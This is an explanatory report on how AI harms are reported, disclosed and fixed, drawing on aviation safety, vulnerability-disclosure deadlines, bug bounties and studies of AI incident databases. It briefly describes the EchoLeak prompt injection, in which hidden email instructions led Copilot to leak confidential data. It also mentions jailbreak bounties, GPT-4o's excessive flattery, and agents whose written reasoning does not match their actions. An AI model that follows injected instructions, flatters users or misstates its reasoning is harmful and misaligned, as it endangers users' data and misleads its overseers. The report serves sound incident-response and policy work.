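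Compulsory reporting doesn't rely on goodwill, but companies can report only the crashes they know about. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some record very little, so the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A company whose cars send back detailed data will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if its software is no worse. Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles have driven, so the crash counts can't show which system is safer.

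NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would want all three to work out why the software failed. The published fields NHTSA lists describe the vehicle, the road and the crash, but not later repairs. The files can show that the regulator knew about a crash, but tracing a software recall back to the report that prompted it requires other records.

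### What an AI investigator needs

AI systems have nothing quite like a cockpit voice recorder, though their makers often hold similar information. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator would need after an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account.

An investigator first needs activity logs that record what the user asked, what the agent read, the reasoning it wrote out and what it then did. The investigator also needs details of the system, including the exact version and a log of recent changes, and in serious cases enough access to rerun the same model under the same conditions. The investigator must also know which tools the agent could use, what permissions it had and what errors the tools returned.

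The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows the limits of public information about an incident. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft patched the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from public information whether Copilot misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two failures would probably need different repairs. Outsiders also can't tell how much risk remains after the patch, so they don't know whether it fixed the root cause or only contained the problem.

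Even the company may struggle to find the cause of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Any user could see the problem and any journalist could report it, but only someone who knew what had changed in training could have suggested the explanation OpenAI tentatively gave, which was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

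Journalists can get a user's own copy of a conversation, and sometimes a leak or a court filing. They normally can't get the rest of the evidence, because it contains other people's private data and the company's trade secrets. The company may also delete it soon. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default and kept them longer in some cases, such as when it detected violations of its rules. In the invented chatbot case, the newspaper called 98 days after the mother complained. A company with a 30-day limit would have deleted its logs by then, unless her complaint had prompted someone to save them. A formal report is useful even if nobody acts on it at once, provided it obliges the company to keep the evidence.

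A company that has all the data may still analyse it badly or not share what it learns. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to give outside investigators logs and access on request. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

### The Californian proposal

The fullest proposal to apply these ideas to AI comes from a working group set up by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that no safety policy can prevent every harm, so the government needs to learn what happens after companies release their models. The companies know far more about this than the government does. The working group proposes "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm from drugs and vaccines already in use.

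Bommasani and colleagues expect four benefits. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Companies would find faults early, before they led to expensive failures. Government and industry would work from the same information. And the system would be fairly cheap for companies, which would have to report only when something had gone wrong. It might cost the government more. One estimate puts the cost of handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents in the United States at billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably much larger.

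Bommasani and colleagues would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a short list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. Reports could stay confidential, but agencies might pass anonymised findings to other developers. This would address the problem exposed by the TWA crash, where one airline knew about a danger and its competitor did not. Elsewhere in the same report, they also argue that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely.

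The argument for secrecy is stronger in finance, because early news of a trading failure could start a panic or help rivals exploit it. Gupta and colleagues say that financial firms already report such failures to regulators in confidence, but that the lessons seldom reach anyone beyond senior risk officers. They propose an international database that leaves out dates and gives prices and volumes only as percentages, so that nobody can identify the firm. Their test on 2,999 invented incidents shows that analysts could find patterns in such data, but not that firms would trust the system or that it would prevent failures.

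### Objections and replies

Bommasani and colleagues concede that people often don't report even when the law requires it, as with vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. Airlines want to prevent crashes, for example, but a company whose chatbot flatters its users has more mixed incentives, because users may like being flattered.

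ASRS gets individuals to report by protecting their licences, but an AI engineer has no licence and risks her job instead. Existing whistleblower laws may not help her, since many cover only breaches of the law, and releasing a model without the tests that the company's own policy requires may be dangerous but legal. Outside researchers who break a company's terms of service by testing its model risk losing their accounts or being sued. Wider whistleblower protection could help employees, and researchers could be given a legal safe harbour, which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for in March 2024. Bommasani and colleagues suggest relaxing some reporting duties for developers who test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. Each of these measures would need a new law or a change in company policy, so the aviation model can't simply be copied.

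Critics also point out that aviation has a regulator that can compel changes. NASA cannot correct problems itself and relies on others, above all the FAA, to do so. No single US agency has comparable power over general-purpose AI. Bommasani and colleagues reply that existing agencies could deal with many AI harms under their current powers, and that the reports would show where new powers are needed. Their reply is reasonable for a medical chatbot or a driverless car, but less convincing for harms that no agency covers, where a report might only document the gap.

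The most serious objection is that a confidential system can hide inaction, and the Washington collision supports it. In the years before the crash, pilots and controllers reported close calls near the airport through several systems, and some of their reports mentioned problems that investigators later found. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes there came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times. "The data was in their own systems," Homendy said of the FAA, in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review that data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. Some people may also have stopped reporting. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board heard that FAA staff feared retaliation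 and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

Supporters can fairly reply that the reporting worked and the FAA failed to act on it. On that view, the remedy is to hold the recipient accountable for its response, for example by setting a deadline for a reply and having an independent body judge it. The NTSB already does something similar when it rates the FAA's responses to its recommendations. But a rating has little effect if nobody outside the industry is paying attention. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require air-tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate and it would not add to them. The Washington collision happened about two months later. In an NTSB simulation, such equipment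 would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20. At the board's hearing the following summer, a senior FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment in all newly built aircraft.

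## The case for private reports with a publication deadline

The FAA could turn down the NTSB's advice in November 2024 with few consequences, because few people outside aviation knew about it. Security researchers have long had the same trouble getting software makers to act, and many now use coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker in private, then publishes the details after a fix or when a deadline runs out. Engineers get the technical facts from the private report, and their managers have a reason to let them work on a fix before the deadline.

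### From notice to publication

The best-documented example of private reporting with a publication deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. Project Zero (2019), a question-and-answer page that has since been updated, explains the rules the team used from 2021 until November 2026. Suppose a researcher on the team reported a flaw in a phone's image software on 1 March. Under those rules, the phone company would get a detailed description of the flaw and a warning that the report would become public in 90 days, on 30 May.

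The company then confirms or disputes the flaw. If it refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the refusal, which gives the company a reason to investigate properly before refusing. Some software makers never reply. Anthropic also reports flaws in other people's software, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says it will now try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between the people who find flaws and the software makers.

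By about 8 March the public knows that a report exists. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. He mainly wanted to shorten a delay that outsiders seldom see, such as when a chip maker corrects its code but phone companies take a long time to build the correction into an update. A phone keeps the flaw until its owner installs that update.

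If the company ships a fix on 20 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 20 May, which leaves people 30 days to install it. If there is no fix by 30 May, the team publishes the details then, unless the company has promised a fix by 13 June. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

### How long the deadline should be

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let makers decide when to publish the flaws they reported. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Makers have less reason to hurry because most of the harm falls on their users. But a researcher who publishes before a fix exists also tells attackers about the flaw.

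Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a body acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software's maker, knowing the publication date, decides when to patch. Left alone, the maker typically patches later than would be best for society. The body can get an earlier patch by shortening the secret period, but the maker may then miss the date and leave users exposed.

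In this example with invented figures, an unpatched flaw costs users $10,000 a day while it is secret, because a few attackers find it for themselves, and $100,000 a day once it is public. The maker bears a fifth of these losses through lost sales. Writing the patch costs the maker $200,000 if it takes 100 days, $400,000 if it takes 60 and $1.2 million if it takes 30.

| Publication | Maker's cost, patch on day 100 | Patch on day 60 | Patch on day 30 | Maker chooses | Users lose |
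|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.40m | $0.52m | $1.26m | Day 100 | $1.0m |
| Day 60 | $1.12m | $0.52m | $1.26m | Day 60 | $0.6m |
| Day 30 | $1.66m | $1.06m | $1.26m | Day 60 | $3.3m |

A 60-day deadline brings the patch forward by 40 days. A 30-day deadline leaves users worse off than no deadline, because the maker finds it cheaper to miss the date, and attackers then have a month to exploit the published flaw. But if AI coding tools cut the cost of the 30-day patch to $0.6 million, the maker would meet the deadline and users would lose only $0.3 million. The best deadline therefore depends on how fast makers can work and how long a flaw is likely to stay secret.

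### Patching before and after publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect of publication on real flaws, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. It estimated that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reported that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely, which matches the earlier 137% increase. Its abstract has no estimate in days, so the 29-day figure comes from the 2006 version.

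The figure of 2.37 is a hazard ratio, meaning that publication multiplied by 2.37 the chance that a maker would patch a still-unpatched flaw in the next short interval. If makers had a 5% chance of patching a secret flaw in any given week, publication would raise this to about 12%, and they would patch half of such flaws in under six weeks instead of more than 13. Publication mostly changed when makers patched, because they patched nearly everything eventually, so the ratio does not mean that they fixed 137% more flaws. In the copy of the data that the blog Shape of Code later analysed, 2,081 of 2,242 records ended with a patch.

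Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. Public flaws lasted longer than those only the maker knew about, which seems at first to contradict the argument above. But the post's author suggests that finders tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and that makers patch dangerous flaws first. If so, the private flaws were patched faster because they were more urgent. Studies of press coverage have the opposite bias because journalists prefer severe cases, so coverage may appear to speed up fixes more than it does.

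The author then adjusts for severity, year and type of maker, and concludes that privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. His printed results don't support that conclusion, which would have agreed with Arora and colleagues. He used a Cox model, the standard tool for this kind of data, in which a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source makers are positive, which matches Arora and colleagues' findings on both. The averaged coefficient for private disclosure is also positive, so unless he described that variable the wrong way round, privately disclosed flaws were patched sooner on average. For a flaw of average severity, however, the result reverses in 2003. He also calls the model's quality very poor. The post is a good warning against comparing raw averages, but it can't confirm or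 refute the effect of publication.

Arora and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they controlled for severity and type of maker and got consistent results from a second data set. Some doubt remains about whether publication caused the patches, since a finder who hears that a patch is nearly ready may decide to publish. The data are also more than twenty years old. And a hazard ratio for disclosure measures what makers do after a flaw is public, whereas a deadline is meant to make them act before then to avoid embarrassment.

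### What makers do under a deadline

Makers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to them from 2019 to 2021 (Schoen, 2022). The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. About 84% of the fixes came within the 90-day deadline, and another 10% came in the two-week grace period that the team allows when a fix is imminent.

In web browsers, at least, most of the delay came after engineers had published a fix. For 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects, engineers published corrected code after nine days on average, and users then waited another 37 days for a release that contained it. Managers can shorten the wait for a release by changing the release schedule. Project Zero says that one company doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the deadlines.

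On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from that year that makers had closed, either by fixing the flaw or by declining to. Makers took 48 days on average to close them, with a median of 42, but these figures look better than they should because they leave out 50 reports that were still open. It is fairer to count only the 46 reports old enough for the 90-day deadline to have passed. Makers had closed 37 of those (80%) in time and three late. The other six were overdue, and five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of the Pixel reports had been open for 231 days. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, a flaw reported to Meta took 148 days and three in a component called BigWave took about 200.

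Most makers meet the deadline, and the researchers' earlier experience suggests they would have been slower without it, though the whole industry has changed since then and there is no comparison group. Schoen cautions that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as special, because they trust the team and know that it will publish. This is roughly what supporters of deadlines would predict, but it also means that makers shouldn't be expected to act as quickly on a report from a stranger.

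Deadlines may also speed up some fixes by delaying others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. If a company moves all its engineers to a flaw with a deadline, a worse flaw reported without one has to wait. The average fix time for Project Zero's reports would improve, but users would be no safer.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

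In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within days of each other. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would now publish 90 days after a report whether or not the maker had fixed the flaw. The period drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic is cutting its period from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

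Both organisations argue that AI models find flaws so easily that someone else, possibly a criminal, will probably find the same flaw soon. For example, Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that the firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. In the invented example, quicker rediscovery would bring the daily harm from a secret flaw closer to that from a public one, so secrecy would protect users less.

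Makers warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users before makers had learned to work faster, and that some makers might give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Silvanovich is phasing in the change because of these dangers, which appear in the bottom row of the table.

A deadline also has to be believable. Anthropic admits that it reported some severe flaws more than 90 days ago and has not published them, although its own policy called for publication. It has given the maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may be reasonable when a few volunteers run an open-source project, but each postponement gives the next maker a reason to doubt that flaws will be published on time. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. It is still asking researchers and operators how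 long the disclosure period should be.

### What AI companies accept

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws that it reports to other makers, not to users' complaints about how Claude behaves. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a system for reporting faults in model behaviour in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They asked for standard report forms, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected, because a fault in one company's model often appears in others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how companies might subscribe to the reports they need. Meta, for instance, could receive every report tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model.

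At present, anyone who finds such a fault has to notify each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Many researchers didn't know that the developers' channels existed. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. This should get reports to the right people, but companies still need a reason to act on them.

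Several developers pay outsiders for reports, mostly about faults that resemble security flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public "safety bug bounty" in March. It accepts reports of an outsider's text taking over a user's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of various leaks and account abuses. It excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Other faults may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI handles the most worrying jailbreaks in a private programme. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biological safety test.

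Anthropic also separates security reports from reports about behaviour. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists bounties for security flaws and for weaknesses in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, and gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems. The security bounty pays only for reports detailed enough to reproduce the problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its AI bounty programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

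The mother in the homework chatbot case would probably not qualify for any of these bounties, because nobody attacked the chatbot, her son's conversation might come out differently if repeated, and she couldn't name a discrete fix. She would have to use an ordinary form for reporting bad content, which would serve her less well than a bounty programme serves a security researcher with a reproducible flaw. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's version of this form offers neither public disclosure nor coordination with other organisations.

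### Faults without a clean patch

A patch for ordinary software usually changes particular lines of code, and an engineer can check that the flaw is gone. A model's behaviour is harder to check. Suppose the homework chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice in 60% of test conversations before retraining and in 5% afterwards. The company might call this a fix, but the mother might disagree. A tester who tried ten conversations with the retrained model would have about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous advice.

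Project Zero already has a milder form of this problem. Its researchers often exchange several messages with a maker before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed, and Silvanovich expects more arguments as makers try measures such as temporarily disabling code. Partly for this reason, the team will now publish on day 90 in every case, and will still say whether the maker has fixed the flaw. People who report AI faults could also publish on day 90 and describe what the company had done, so that readers could judge whether it had removed the cause or only blocked a topic.

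The rule would be dangerous for some faults. If a universal jailbreak gets around biological safeguards and the company can't yet stop it, publication gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it. OpenAI has good reason to keep its programme for such jailbreaks private. Publishing a report of bad dieting advice, however, gives attackers nothing useful and warns other parents, so the case for a long period of secrecy is weak. Yet the bounty programmes mostly leave out this kind of fault.

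It may also be unclear who should receive the report. The homework company may rent its model from a larger developer, and either could have caused the fault. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, but that most forms ask only for the model's name. Phone makers and their chip suppliers have a similar problem, which is why Willis wanted companies further down the chain to know early that a report existed. Naming both the chatbot company and its supplier within a week would make it harder for each to wait for the other to act.

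Security staff can rank flaws on a common severity scale, but AI developers and incident databases use different lists of harms that can't be matched to one another. Silvanovich would not use severity to set publication dates anyway, because attackers can find a mild flaw as easily as a serious one. But her team reports only flaws whose impact it has demonstrated, and she accepts that makers may treat poor reports differently. A chatbot company would receive complaints of every quality, and someone would have to decide which ones the publication deadline applies to, especially if legislators wrote that deadline into AI incident law.

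The mother could set her own deadline by telling the company on 3 March that she would publish the conversations on 1 June. But the company would have no reason to think that many people would read them, and it might dispute that they were typical. Unless a newspaper or a body like CERT/CC backed her, the company would probably send her the same automatic reply it sent to her complaint.

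## How often AI harms are fixed only after press attention

Nobody appears to have measured how often companies fix AI harms only after press attention. The closest studies count what companies, courts and regulators did about incidents that were already public. These studies give a rough idea of how often a publicised harm leads to a reported fix, but they can't show how many fixes needed publicity, because that would require a record of unpublicised fixes. The Russian study had something close to that in the Moscow bank's bulletin, but no comparable list seems to exist for AI.

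### How many incidents get a response

Since early 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have tagged reports in which the organisation responsible for an incident responds to it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database as it stood on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since tagging began had a response, and the total including older incidents was 48.

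Even these figures are too high. Richards and colleagues read the reports tagged as responses and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible. Many of the reports described what others had done. For example, after fake AI-generated nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, editors tagged 21 responses, which covered parents, the school, the police and legislators. Other reports contained only a quotation that a journalist or regulator had obtained. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, a spokesperson for its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured the publisher that humans wrote them.

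Five tagged reports contained official statements that the organisation had volunteered. The paper gives the total as 163 tagged reports in most places but as 64 in one. The 64 is probably a slip, since five out of 163 leaves the 97%, while five out of 64 would leave 92%.

One of the five statements was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. In another, Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis, and said it was working on a fix. Richards and colleagues found that the companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. None of the five is therefore good evidence of a root-cause fix.

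Companies may still have responded to many of the other incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a looser definition of a response and a different archive, the AIAAIC Repository. A language model searched the summaries and linked articles of 1,060 incidents for any public statement by the party responsible, including denials and excuses. It found one in 541 incidents (51%), and in 489 of those at least one statement came from an AI company.

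Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly still in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They took 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and gave a language model one news article for each. The model listed any reported action taken after the incident, whether a lawsuit by a victim or a repair by the company. It found at least one action in 6,902 entries, and the researchers classified 6,893 of these after losing nine to a formatting error.

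| What counts as a response | Incidents examined | Share with one |
|---|---|---|
| An official statement volunteered by the organisation responsible | 962 in the AIID | 0.5% at most |
| Any report the editors tagged as a response | Those added to the AIID since tagging began | 5.8% |
| Any public statement by the party responsible | 1,060 in the AIAAIC Repository | 51% |
| Any reported action by anyone | 1,200 in the AIID | 95% |

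The first and last rows describe the same database at slightly different dates, so a claim that AI companies "respond" to some percentage of incidents means little without a definition of "respond".

Richards and colleagues also argue that a response is no more likely when it is obvious who is responsible. One organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with tagged responses. This is weak evidence about how companies respond, because most of the tags record other people's reactions. The difference may mean only that parents and legislators speak up more when nobody knows who made a deepfake.

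### From a statement to a repair

A statement is at best a first step toward fixing a harm. Xiao and colleagues also counted more substantial responses. Companies or others removed content or recalled a product in 121 incidents (11%), changed the system's design or development in 112 (11%), and permanently withdrew a product, feature or dataset in 47 (4%). Victims received compensation in 65 (6%).

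Removing content usually only contains the harm, because the system can produce the same content again. Design changes come closest to root-cause fixes, and LinkedIn probably fixed a root cause when it revised a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias. But design changes also include added safeguards, which may only block the symptom. Xiao and colleagues found at least one removal, design change, withdrawal or change to laws or policies in 28% of incidents.

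These percentages help to show, in part, whether publicity is enough to get a system fixed. Nearly all these harms had reached the news or another public source, but in most cases no reported change to the system followed. Publicity can fail even when the reporting is thorough. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, exposed problems with a system that the consultancy McKinsey had supplied to predict violence at the Rikers Island jail in New York, but the jail kept using it.

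The true rate of fixes after publicity is probably higher than the reported rate, because companies do not announce every repair and a journalist who covers a failure may never check whether it was fixed. Xiao and colleagues say that companies' statements typically follow media scrutiny, legal threats or public backlash. They do not count how many followed each, so their work can't separate the effect of press coverage from that of legal threats.

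Popchanovska and colleagues started from a list of risk controls that MIT researchers had drawn from published frameworks. The list described what organisations ought to do, so it had no place for a company that denied everything. They added four categories:

| Added category | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Switching off a feature, pausing use in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
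| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, prosecutions, fines, official orders | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest figures among the three databases, and one entry can belong to several categories. The percentages exclude the 2,803 entries for which the model found no reported action, so they would be lower as shares of all entries. Popchanovska and colleagues think the low figure for denial is an underestimate. Journalists can report that a company rejects an accusation, but they seldom write about a company that ignores a complaint.

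They also warn that a reported action may never have happened. Their categories treat a promise the same as a completed repair, and sometimes include advice to users that nobody gave in response to the incident. A company may not keep its promise. After errors turned up in AI-written articles on the technology site CNET, the company told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but in February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

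Classification also introduced errors. One entry concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having killed two of his sons. The model labelled the entry as a restriction, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a separate news-summary tool. The model missed the restriction in another entry, which reported that CNET's owner had paused AI-written articles. A second language model rated 86.7% of 375 sampled extracted statements as faithful to the article. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution, which can make an allegation read as fact.

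Timing is a bigger problem when trying to determine what prompted a fix. Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first article linked to each entry, so a repair made a month later is missing from their data. If that article was also the first one published, any fix it mentions came before publication. The company may have made the fix because a reporter called, or weeks before any reporter knew about the fault, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

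### Who tells the public first

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* gives slightly more information about the order of events. It covers 202 reports of privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, also from the AIAAIC Repository, and records who first revealed each incident to the public. Some incidents had more than one source.

Victims and other members of the public were a source in 76 incidents (38%), and the media in 49 (24%). Police, courts and regulators revealed 46 (23%), and researchers or fact-checkers 22 (11%). Companies that developed AI systems revealed six (3%), organisations that used them four (2%), and whistleblowers three. Developers were mainly responsible for 67 of the incidents, so they rarely made their own failures public.

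The press may matter in more than a quarter of cases, because the researchers asked who first told the public, not who first told the company. A victim may have complained to the company for months before posting online, and a newspaper may then have carried the post to millions of people. The researchers also counted a journalist who was a victim as a victim.

Developers took corrective or protective measures in 20 of the 202 incidents (10%), and someone restricted or abandoned the system in 17 (8%). The 10% figure is close to the 11% that Xiao and colleagues found for design changes, but both studies used the same repository and probably share many incidents, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

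In August 2024 it emerged that ChatGPT could imitate users' voices without permission. The researchers list this as a case that the developer itself disclosed, and note that it used automatic classifiers to detect and block such output. Supporters of formal reporting hope for fixes like this, made without pressure from the press. But the case is in the repository only because the company made it public, and researchers could not have counted it if the company had added the classifiers without saying so.

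### Why the databases can't give the share

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. In the homework chatbot case, someone must first be able to detect the harm to the boy, and then recognise the chatbot's part in it. A record of the conversations must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

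Small disadvantages at each filter compound quickly. If a harm has a 90% chance of passing each one, about 531 of every 1,000 such harms enter the database. If the chance is 50%, only about 16 do. A fault that a company has quietly fixed is especially likely to drop out at the fourth filter, because the company holds the record and has little reason to share it.

Suppose companies fix 1,000 AI faults in a year, 100 after press coverage and 900 before or without it (all numbers are invented). A news-based database records 90 of the 100 but only 10 of the 900. Those 10 may be included because later articles mentioned the repairs.

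| | Fixed after coverage | Fixed before or without coverage | Total | Share after coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Missing from the database | 10 | 890 | 900 | 1% |
| All fixes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Someone who studied the database would find that 90% of fixes followed coverage, but the true figure is 10%. If there were 10,000 faults, including those that nobody fixed, companies fixed only 1% of them after coverage.

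A larger database collected in the same way would not correct the estimate. Ten times as many entries in the same proportions would still give the wrong answer of 90%, and the researcher would be more confident in it.

The researcher could correct the figure by finding out how much more likely the database is to record a fix that followed coverage than one that didn't. In the example, it records 90% of fixes that followed coverage and about 1.1% of the rest, a ratio of 81. Fixes that followed coverage outnumber the others nine to one in the database, and dividing those odds by 81 gives one to nine, which is the true 10%. If the ratio were only nine, the same odds in the database would mean that half of all fixes followed coverage. Nobody knows this ratio for any of the real databases.

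*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a more cautious method from the economist Charles Manski, which gives the range of answers the data allow. Applied to this question, the method takes the share *s* found in the database and the fraction *m* of all fixes that the database misses. The missing fixes could all have come without coverage, or could all have followed it, so the true share lies between

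(1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m

If *s* is 90% and a database misses half of all fixes, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The database in the example misses nine tenths, so the range is 9% to 99%, which rules out almost nothing. To calculate such a range, a researcher would also need some idea of how many fixes were missing.

Studies that start from known fixes can also miss those made without publicity. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana, 2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of its harms or potential harms. It found that campaigns for abandonment went through six phases, which could repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Dissemination comes before the decision, so publicity seems to be a regular step towards abandonment. But researchers would find it hard to identify an organisation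 that dropped an algorithm after an internal review, with no campaign against it.

The number of reports attached to an AIID incident is a poor measure of press coverage, so it can't reliably show whether heavily covered incidents led to more fixes than lightly covered ones. Richards and colleagues explain that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the count may depend on how much time that person had. One contributor told them about stopping the search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

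Trends over time in the AIID are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that the database gains more reports when AI attracts more public attention, but that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the database would miss a growing share of harms, and the press's apparent role in getting them fixed could change even if companies behaved as before.

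### What company logs would show

The missing information is mostly inside companies, and Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders can't analyse it while it stays there. A study would need company logs that give the dates of first notice, publication and fix for each fault, and preferably the date of the reporter's first call. Here is what part of such a log might look like for the maker of the homework chatbot, again with invented entries:

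| Fault | First notice | Reporter calls | Article | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dieting advice | 3 March | 9 June | 12 June | 11 June |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 10 January | None | None | 24 January |
| Pupils' names shown to strangers | 2 May | 20 May | 21 May | 9 May |
| Insults in long conversations | 15 April | None | None | None so far |

The company has fixed three of the four faults, and only the fix to the dieting advice came after press contact. That is one third of the fixes, or one quarter of the faults. A news-based database would contain only the dieting advice and the leaked names, so half of its fixes would follow press contact. If it recorded publication dates but not the reporter's calls, neither fix would appear to follow press attention.

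Blocking the topic of dieting on 11 June only contained the problem. If the company retrained the model in September, the log should include that date too, because press coverage may have prompted the block but not the retraining, which the engineers may already have planned. The insults should stay in the count as a fault the company has not yet fixed.

Researchers would also have to choose the faults themselves, because a company's list of engineering tasks would include only the complaints its staff had taken seriously. The mother's letter of 3 March, which got an automatic reply, might not be on that list. It would be better to draw a random sample from everything the company received, including complaints, staff reports and automatic alerts, and follow each item until the company fixed the fault, rejected the report or did nothing. The sample should cover several companies, because one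 that volunteers for such a study probably handles complaints better than most.

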